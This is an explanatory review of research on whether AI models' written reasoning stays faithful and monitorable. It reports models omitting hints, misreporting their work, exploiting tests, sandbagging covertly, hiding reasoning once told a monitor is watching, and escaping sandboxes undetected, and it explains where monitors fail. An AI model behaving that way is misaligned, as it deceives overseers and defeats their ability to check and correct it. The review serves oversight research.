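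The clearest drawback was longer reasoning. With the looser budget, the original GPT-OSS-120B averaged 115 sentences of reasoning on the science questions, up from 71. The share of responses containing at least one passage that clearly shifted the final answer rose only from 42% to 45%, well within the margin of error. On ethical dilemmas, a smaller model's reasoning nearly doubled in length after 50 steps of training and more than tripled after 100. This extra text is part of the monitorability tax, the lost capability or extra computation that developers accept to make reasoning easier to monitor.

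### Where do the costs come from?

Competition between rewards best explains the accuracy lost in the prover-verifier games. The prover lost reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored low, and it was trained to produce incorrect solutions as well as correct ones. Anwar and colleagues left out the reward for correct answers, limited changes to the outputs, and saw no clear loss of accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because they rewarded reasoning for being informative rather than easy to check. But it suggests that how developers combine the goals matters more than any fixed loss of accuracy from rewarding clear writing.

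Longer outputs are a drawback of some methods but not others. The mutual-information objective made reasoning longer, while Xiong and colleagues got more monitorable reasoning by tightening the limit on length. Extra length can also hide a loss of accuracy. A model that solves as many problems as before but needs 60% more text may have become worse at using each step.

The 5.6-point loss from restricting QwQ to Chinese came from forcing the model out of its usual way of writing. A competing reward can't explain it, since the restriction involved no training. Both the free and the restricted reasoning were in words, so the loss doesn't show that verbalizing displaced a nonverbal skill.

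None of these experiments compared answer-only ability before and after a readability reward, so they can't show whether such a reward weakens nonverbal computation. They also relied mostly on mathematics, science and code, where written steps tend to help. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks that people can justify in words, which excludes tasks such as recognizing a face. Face matching would be a better test for damage. Researchers could compare the answer-only scores of two copies of a model, only one of which was trained with a readability reward.

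## Does pressure to explain make models misreport their reasoning?

An explanation can be clear and plausible without matching how the answer came about, as with Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. People give explanations like this too, usually without meaning to mislead.

### People's reasons for their choices

In one experiment, passers-by chose their favorite of several items of clothing. The researchers had randomized the order, but people picked the item on the far right much more often than the others. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

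Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued from experimental evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study they review, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, but they did not report being less afraid. In another study, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then reported having held the new opinion a week earlier.

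Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Good fabric is a plausible reason for preferring a piece of clothing, but its position on the right isn't. This would also explain why people are often correct about their reasons, since the real cause is often the obvious one.

Philosophers still dispute what the clothing experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of it are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper might accurately report that one item felt softer without knowing that its position made it seem softer.

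*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual people giving reasons that could not be the true ones. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

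People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% when the researchers included those mentioned in a later interview. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. The British Psychological Society reports that interviews afterwards suggested people really had missed the swaps, so politeness probably doesn't explain the result.

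These studies show that people asked for a reason will usually give one, even when it can't be the real one. They don't show that more pressure makes reasons less accurate, because everyone in them had to give reasons. A secret swap is also an unusual situation, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Researchers usually don't know what produced the answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

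Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model answers C. The hint probably changed the answer. If the reasoning argues for C on scientific grounds and never mentions the professor, it has left out something important. Researchers repeat this over many questions and calculate:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that changed to match the hint

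If 200 answers change to match the hint and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased the prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks, for example by suggesting an answer or arranging the correct answers to the worked examples in a pattern. This changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention the biases.

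Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key the model wasn't supposed to have, on questions from MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

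Further training with outcome reward made the reasoning modestly more faithful before the improvement leveled off. But when such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. The reward did not depend on whether the model mentioned the hints.

### What newer models acknowledge

In early 2026, Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, also using six kinds of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models' reasoning acknowledged five of the six kinds, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

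| What the hint told the model | Answers that changed to match | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question marks this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

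The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Developers don't seem to have published comparable figures for the newest closed models.

The higher rates don't necessarily mean that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were blunter, which may have made them harder to leave out, and the two studies may have used different versions of R1.

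Faithfulness scores also depend on the judge. Young scored the responses with a second method, which counted a response as faithful if it contained certain phrases linked to the hint and sent unclear cases to three AI judges. Claude applied a stricter test, which was whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% with the second method and 68.3% with Claude. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

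Some apparent omissions may not be real, because a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position, and only 186 answers changed to match it. If about that many changes happened by chance with every hint, the rate for the "earlier conversation" hint would rise from 35.5% to about 50%, while the rate for unauthorized access would rise only from 79% to 84%. This rough correction shows that the test is least reliable for weak hints.

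The pattern across hints only partly fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory. They expected accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An expert's opinion is an obvious reason to choose an answer, but the reasoning left it out almost half the time. In another study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps a hint that points to the right answer is easy to leave out because the model can find a sound argument for that answer without it.

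Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers shown to the user. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt only told them to select one answer, so a final answer could omit the hint simply because it consisted of a letter such as "C".

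#### Does writing more reasoning make it less faithful?

These tests give little sign that pressure to explain makes models misreport their reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although they tested only hints that a user or an expert preferred a particular answer. Outcome reward also modestly improved faithfulness in the Anthropic study. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that breaking a question into smaller ones made the written reasoning more faithful too.

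Still, a hint may affect a model before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), as described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would use a hint. Before any reasoning appeared, the probes did as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought. The written reasoning may therefore sometimes justify an answer that the hint has already made likely. But the activations might only show that the question is hard for the model, which would make the model more likely to use any hint.

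### False reports outside hint tests

Hint tests use artificial prompts, but models also give misleading accounts of ordinary work. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models sometimes misrepresent their work on a task, often with no sign in the reasoning that they planned to deceive. Typically, the model just writes in its chain of thought that it will summarize the work, and the summary is wrong. The post leaves open whether the models intend to deceive or have a habit that happens to produce false summaries. Models that cheated more on tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. That would fit a general tendency to produce something plausible, though the developers' priorities could explain both behaviors.

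A model's reasoning can also show its motive without showing that it has changed the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave older models source documents and tested whether their answers stayed true to them. In 65.1% of its chains of thought on sources classed as "opposing", Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A reader who saw only the reasoning might think this was responsible behavior, and would need the instructions to see that the model had not followed them. GPT-4o's main failure was harder to spot, because in its reasoning it discussed how the document was organized and never mentioned departing from it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful to its sources, at 81.3%.

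### Punishing what the reasoning says

Requiring a model to explain its reasoning still allows it to give a true explanation, but penalizing the content of that reasoning can make the true explanation score worse than a false or incomplete one.

Suppose a model earns 1 point whenever its code passes a test. A shortcut that exploits the test always passes, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. If developers deduct 0.8 points whenever the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, a shortcut it mentions earns 0.2 points and an honest attempt averages 0.4. But a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns 1 point, so training favors taking the shortcut without mentioning it. If developers could deduct the 0.8 points for the shortcut itself, it would earn 0.2 whether or not the model mentioned it, and training would favor the honest attempt.

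Google saw something like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, during an earlier training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, including Argon.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

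Those percentages have different bases. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26% increase would bring the total to 126 at the end. It would have taken about 11 silently at the start and 46 at the end, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The reasoning would still have mentioned most shortcuts, but silent ones would have become about four times as common. The much larger drop in shortcut-related words could mean that the model discussed each shortcut more briefly.

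Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn more generally in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training pressure on written reasoning can lead models to hide misbehavior.

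The accident is evidence that the model's reports changed, not that it lost ability. The pressure also differed from a reward for readable text. A model can write in one language or lay out its steps clearly and still mention every shortcut it takes.

### Training models to acknowledge influences

Training might also make models' reports of their reasoning more accurate. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that helped a reader predict how the model would answer a different version of the question.

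In the main version of their method, the model first answers a question that contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second AI model, the simulator, reads the question, reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would say without the hint. The researchers then compare this prediction with what the first model actually says when the hint is removed. Reasoning that claims to rely on the professor's opinion helps the simulator predict correctly if the opinion changed the answer, but misleads it if the opinion made no difference.

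When the reasoning led the simulator to a wrong prediction, the researchers had the model rewrite it, for example to state that the hint had influenced the answer. They kept a rewrite only if it led the simulator to the right prediction. They then trained the model to produce the successful versions and avoid the misleading ones. This was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

Their score is the square root of the one Xiong and colleagues used, which multiplies the share of influenced answers caught by the share of uninfluenced answers correctly recognized. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 0, because the simulator would recognize none of the uninfluenced answers.

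On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 35 points out of 100. Training also worked better than telling the model about the test or having it reason for longer. An earlier method only trained models to mention hints that a monitor had missed. In a direct comparison, that method improved the score by 5 points and the new method improved it by 27. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

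After the training, a reader can see when a model relies on the professor's hint. The model may still rely on it as much as before, because the training was not meant to stop models from following hints.

The benefits were mostly limited to the kind of influence that the training covered. Hase and Potts also tried the method with more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Training on hints in favor of an answer also didn't help with hints against one. The model seems to have learned the narrower skill of reporting certain kinds of persuasion, because a general ability to recognize what was influencing it should have worked about as well for hints in either direction.

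### Describing activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to describe features in the original model's activations. For example, a good description of a feature that was active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names". The researchers fed the numbers representing each feature into the copy as if they were a word, and trained it to produce a description that other interpretability tools had already generated.

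The researchers checked the descriptions in two ways. For 1,550 features left out of the copy's training, an AI judge compared the copy's descriptions with the existing ones. The researchers also had a simulator use each description to predict which words would activate the feature, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the feature's real activity.

The simulator test doesn't need an existing description, so it also works on a complete list of activations or on the difference between the activations for two similar sentences. In the table, higher scores are better and 100 is perfect.

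| Source of the description | Agreement with existing descriptions | Correlation, complete activations | Correlation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the most similar feature seen in training | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| The same model without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

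The copy did better than a 70-billion-parameter model, almost nine times its size, and better than reusing the description of a similar feature. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the other models had to learn to read activations that weren't their own. When the researchers first taught the larger model to translate between the two models' activations, its agreement with existing descriptions rose from 63.9 to 74.1, almost as high as the copy's.

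Training helped most where good verbal labels already existed. It raised the agreement score on features from 40.1 to 76.2. The improvement carried over only partly to complete activations, which mix many features, have no standard label and are harder to put into words. Their correlation rose from 43.3 to 49.7.

Even a good description of this kind reports what a feature responds to, not how the model uses it. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models on two tasks that involved predicting the effects of changes. In one, a model predicted whether its output would change if its activations for "Paris" were replaced with those for "Rome". In the other, it predicted whether its answer would change without a phrase such as "Hint: B". The researchers checked the predictions by making the changes, and again found that models could explain themselves better than other models could explain them.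 These tests come closer to identifying causes, but the model only has to predict an outcome, not describe how it reaches it.

The original Llama also stayed fixed throughout training, which protected its abilities but meant its own explanations didn't become any more accurate.

### Methods without ready-made descriptions

A model's method can be unfamiliar but still possible to describe. Lindsey and colleagues described in ordinary words how Claude added 36 and 59, although Claude's own account was wrong. Researchers could train a model on traced computations like this one, then test whether it describes its method correctly on new sums.

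The experiments with posters and jam suggest that preferences are harder to describe when they depend on many factors. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to report the preferences behind their choices, such as choices between imaginary condos. The researchers could check these reports because they knew the models' true preferences, which is unusual.

Face matching would be an even harder test, because neither people nor models have good words for what makes a face recognizable. Hase and Potts's approach could apply here because it doesn't require a correct explanation to compare with the model's. The model would describe how it had matched one set of faces, and a reader would use the description to predict its choices, including its mistakes, on another set. If the descriptions didn't improve those predictions even after training, the model might have no useful way to put its method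 into words. None of these studies included such a test, so the evidence that training can make explanations more accurate comes mostly from cases where the influence or feature already had a name.

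## How much oversight does written reasoning provide?

An overseer doesn't need a complete account of how a model reached its answer. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning isn't fully faithful, because it leaves out a fact the model used, but a monitor that can supply that fact itself can still follow the steps.

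Guan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore care about faithfulness only where a gap in the written reasoning would affect what a monitor can infer. Omitting a motive may be harmful, unlike omitting a multiplication fact. In the hint tests, models often left out what influenced them, so an overseer needs some reason to expect the important parts to appear in the text.

### Why some reasoning has to be written down

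Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model has to write down part of any harmful plan that takes too many consecutive steps for one forward pass. A transformer can return results from its top layers to its bottom ones only by writing them down, so a computation with that many steps must go through the text at some point.

Suppose a model can do 20 consecutive steps in one pass and a plan takes 200. It needs at least ten passes, so it has to write down at least nine intermediate results. An overseer would see those results but not the steps between them, though the results may be enough to reveal what the model is doing.

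The architecture guarantees only that the text contains information the model uses, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues argue that people usually can, because models learn from text written by people and so tend to use words in their ordinary senses. But a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings.

They distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. Models often write down things they could have worked out silently. For example, some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, though they probably didn't need to write it to exploit the flaw. Propensity can expose misconduct that takes little reasoning, but it is less dependable than necessity, because further training or a model's awareness that someone is reading could weaken it.

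The necessity argument has two gaps. First, some harmful actions are simple and may not require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require planning, but they call this an open question. Second, a model may need to write down only the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task. Sabotaging a software project involves a lot of ordinary programming, and a model might need to write out its reasoning about the code but not its intention to sabotage the project. The second gap looks more serious because retaining an intention takes very little computation.

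### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built a test around the necessity argument. They gave five reasoning models hard problems, kept only the correct answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales:

- Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could read and follow the reasoning. The text has to be in the language of the question.
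- Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that this person would need to reach the same answer.

A complete proof written in Chinese in reply to an English question would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The scores would be reversed for a fluent English text with none of the necessary steps.

The researchers chose hard problems because a model may solve an easy one without written reasoning and then write a justification. They left out wrong answers because a model that can't solve a problem may write confused reasoning even if it hides nothing.

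To check the grader, they damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score by at least half. Deleting steps lowered the coverage score, often without affecting legibility. The table shows the models' scores as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
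| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The lapses were occasional, but some were large. In some cases R1 left out most of the required calculations, and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning had never mentioned.

High coverage shows that a reader could reach the answer from the text, not that the model used the text to reach it. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would get the highest coverage score, because anyone who follows it will arrive at 95. Using hard problems makes it less likely that the model reached the answer without the text, but doesn't rule it out. One of the benchmarks, GPQA, is multiple-choice, and a model that could pick the right option immediately might still write a full argument for it. A stricter test would use only questions that the same model gets wrong when it has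 to answer immediately.

Emmons and colleagues also warn that their scores measure how models reason by default. A model trying to hide something might score just as well.

### Scoring what a monitor catches

OpenAI measures more directly whether a monitor can detect particular behavior. It uses the same score as Xiong and colleagues, g-mean2, which multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags (the true-positive rate) by the share of good cases that it does not flag (the true-negative rate).

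Suppose a model completes 1,000 coding tasks and cheats on 100 of them. A monitor flags 90 of the cheats, along with 180 of the 900 honest solutions. It therefore catches 0.90 of the cheats and clears 0.80 of the honest solutions, and multiplying these rates gives a score of 0.72. It judges 810 solutions correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would judge 900 correctly but score 0, because it would catch no cheating.

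The score doesn't show what share of the alarms are false, which in this example is two-thirds. If the model cheated only once in 1,000 tasks, the same monitor would raise more than 200 false alarms for each cheat it caught, and its score would still be 0.72. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect its effect. They run each problem 30 times with the addition and 30 times without. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the hinted answers, and nobody should expect a monitor to find its influence in the other 40%. Young's test did not correct for hinted answers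 the model would have given anyway, which made its results for weak hints hard to interpret.

With only 30 runs of each kind, a hint can also seem to have an effect by chance. Guan and colleagues now use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the effect is real, and calculate the score from the other 12. Under their rule, a rise from 4 hinted answers in 18 to 10 counts as real, but a rise from 4 to 9 doesn't. If they used the same runs for both, the problems that passed would include many lucky results, and the effect would look too large.

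This correction removed an apparent decline in monitors' ability to recognize sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) during one large training run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitors were being marked down for missing something that hadn't happened.

### Astra is harder to monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

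In one test, OpenAI planted a secret as bait on an isolated storage system and told the model Astra to break in and take it. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful theft. OpenAI then told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor caught substantially fewer thefts. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, still caught every theft.

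Sandbagging is harder to catch from actions, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. OpenAI told both models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that searched their reasoning for signs of sandbagging flagged nearly all of the questions that Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

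The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which looks for misbehavior in general, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on this test. The specialized monitor did find evidence of sandbagging in Sol's reasoning, so an overseer can have informative text and still miss the problem by not looking for the right thing.

Astra was much worse at concealment when it needed to write out its reasoning. OpenAI gave it math problems to solve secretly while it worked on a programming task. Each problem normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it was unlikely to solve them silently. Astra got the answers, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the math every time. This is the best available support for the necessity argument in a leading model. However, the test favored the monitor, which was looking for irrelevant math, and math stands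 out in a programming task. Harmful programming would be harder to distinguish from ordinary programming.

These tests mostly show what Astra can do when told to misbehave. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

### How much can Astra do without writing?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, also tested Astra, and OpenAI included the results in its system card. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Sol has a 50% chance of solving a math problem that takes people 3.6 minutes, while Astra has the same chance with one that takes people 30.9 minutes. Astra can therefore often solve a ten-minute problem without written reasoning, whereas Sol would usually have needed to work it out in text, so the necessity argument no longer applies to that problem.

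The estimate for Astra may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in its training data. Math is also only a rough guide to other kinds of work, so the figure could be quite different for silently planning sabotage.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as a safeguard. About six months later, AISI undercut that reassurance when it found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol, though control became much weaker over long stretches of text.

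Astra's reasoning is also more compressed than that of earlier models. AISI could generally understand it, but more of the phrases were unclear. Outside overseers often see only a summary of the reasoning, which may be a more basic problem. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of those summaries were missing.

AISI tested abilities that could make Astra harder to monitor. It did not test whether Astra escapes monitors, and it ran out of time for tests in which the model uses tools to work through a task.

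### Is the architecture responsible?

draganover cites a report in *The Information* that Astra is a looped transformer. Looping would let a model take more steps silently, which is exactly what the necessity argument assumes it can't do. But the researcher Sebastian Raschka, whose analysis the technology site Sify describes, cautions that no public evidence shows that looping made Astra harder to monitor.

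Ordinary progress alone might explain at least part of the decline. Pachocki and colleagues studied how well models answer without written reasoning and how well they control their chain of thought. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though they describe both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. If they are right, avoiding looped architectures would slow the decline but not stop it.

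Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. The news site The Stack quotes Pachocki as warning, about a day before OpenAI announced Astra's rollout, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

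### Trends across developers

On December 2, 2026, AISI published a wider set of results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that Astra, without writing any working, solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The system card gives 30.9 minutes for Astra instead of 40, so these estimates are rough, but both are several times the earlier record. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out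 in normal use.

In another test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across the experiment. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of its runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

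This monitor never saw the reasoning, so the test can't show how much the reasoning would have helped. But the result makes actions look like a weaker substitute for written reasoning if that reasoning becomes less informative. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### What does verbalization pressure add?

Some of this oversight requires no pressure on the content of the reasoning. A model that can't solve a problem without written reasoning will learn to write it under outcome reward alone, if it has room, because writing leads to more correct answers. The secret math problems show how this helps an overseer.

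Pressure on the wording or content can make the text easier to read, as DeepSeek-AI's language reward did, and can get a model to write down what it could otherwise leave out, as in the training developed by Anwar and colleagues. The high legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues found probably have several causes. The need to reason in writing explains why there was any reasoning to grade, but its readability comes more from the human text the models learned from and, for R1 at least, from deliberate training.

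Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much necessity and propensity each contribute to catching misconduct, even in the published successes, and that the usual hint tests can't separate the two. Researchers could separate them by first making a model answer every question immediately, then scoring the monitor separately on the questions the model could and couldn't solve that way. Suppose the monitor scored 0.9 where the model needed written reasoning and 0.5 where it didn't. If a reward for informative reasoning raised the second score to 0.7 and left the first unchanged, the gain of 0.2 would be the effect of the pressure to verbalize.

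Those extra gains come on tasks that a model can do silently, and writing does harm on some of these tasks. For example, an overseer would have learned little from the rules GPT-4o wrote for artificial grammars about how it made its better judgments silently. Pressure to verbalize does more harm than good on a task like that. It makes more sense when the overseer wants to know something simple, such as whether the model intends to cheat, because the model can state that in a sentence without having to describe a skill.

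### Paying for more visible reasoning

Developers could also choose a model that depends more on its text and accept the extra computing this requires, called a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a smaller one uses a third as much computing per token but needs 5,000 tokens to be equally accurate. The smaller model then uses as much computing as 1,667 of the large model's tokens, or about 67% more. In exchange, the model has to do more of its work in the text, and developers don't have to reward it for what it writes.

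The extra text is worth generating only if it is informative. In one of OpenAI's sandbox tests, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught Astra more often when the model reasoned for longer, apparently because Astra was more likely to mention its secret task. But Xiong and colleagues found that a small model became harder to monitor when they let it write longer responses during training.

The tax can also be a loss of capability. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if a model becomes less monitorable during training, its developer might release an earlier checkpoint and give up the later improvements. But they say a developer could reasonably accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor if training its reasoning directly made it much better aligned.

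## Can models compute in their own way and still be overseen?

Overseers can learn what a model is doing without making it write everything down. Developers could let it reason in whatever way works and have a second model explain the result. They could also read its activations directly, or ask for written reasoning only on certain tasks.

| Approach | What the model must put into words | Main cost | What stays hidden |
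|---|---|---|---|
| A separate explainer | Whatever helps it answer | Delay and mistakes in the retelling | Anything it worked out without writing |
| Reading activations | Nothing | Building the reader and checking its claims | Anything the reader misses |
| Writing on selected tasks | Its reasoning on those tasks | Lower accuracy on some of them | Reasoning on all the other tasks |

### A separate explainer

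Voice assistants need this kind of separation because a chain of thought full of equations is hard to follow when read aloud. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*. They prompted or fine-tuned a model to reason in short, speakable sentences. They also left the original model unchanged and trained a smaller one to retell its reasoning, either after the original had finished or while it was still working.

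The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school math and college science, along with listeners' ratings of how easy the spoken answers were to understand (out of 5).

| Method | Math accuracy | Science accuracy | Math rating | Science rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 92.7% | 50.7% | 4.48 | 3.75 |
| Prompted to be speakable | 87.6% | 45.1% | 4.52 | 3.90 |
| Fine-tuned to be speakable | 68.7% | 22.0% | 4.52 | 3.80 |
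| Separate explainer, afterwards | 93.2% | 47.4% | 4.55 | 3.82 |
| Separate explainer, during reasoning | 92.7% | 47.3% | 4.23 | 3.87 |

The separate explainer kept most of the accuracy that the other remedies lost. The difference was larger for GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy on science fell from 55.6% to 34.5% when it was prompted to be speakable, but only to about 53% with an explainer.

Comprehension hardly changed. Most differences in ratings were about as small as their margins of error, and the listeners judged how easy an answer sounded, not whether it was right. The explainer more clearly helped by shortening answers, cutting the math ones from about 150 words to 44.

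The fine-tuned model's answers were just as short, which probably hurt its performance by leaving little room for intermediate steps. Woo and colleagues didn't test whether it could still solve the problems when allowed to write at length, so the drop could reflect either interference or a lasting loss of ability.

Retelling the reasoning adds errors. When an explainer with half a billion parameters replaced one with 3 billion, science accuracy fell to 42.1%, even though the reasoning model was the same.

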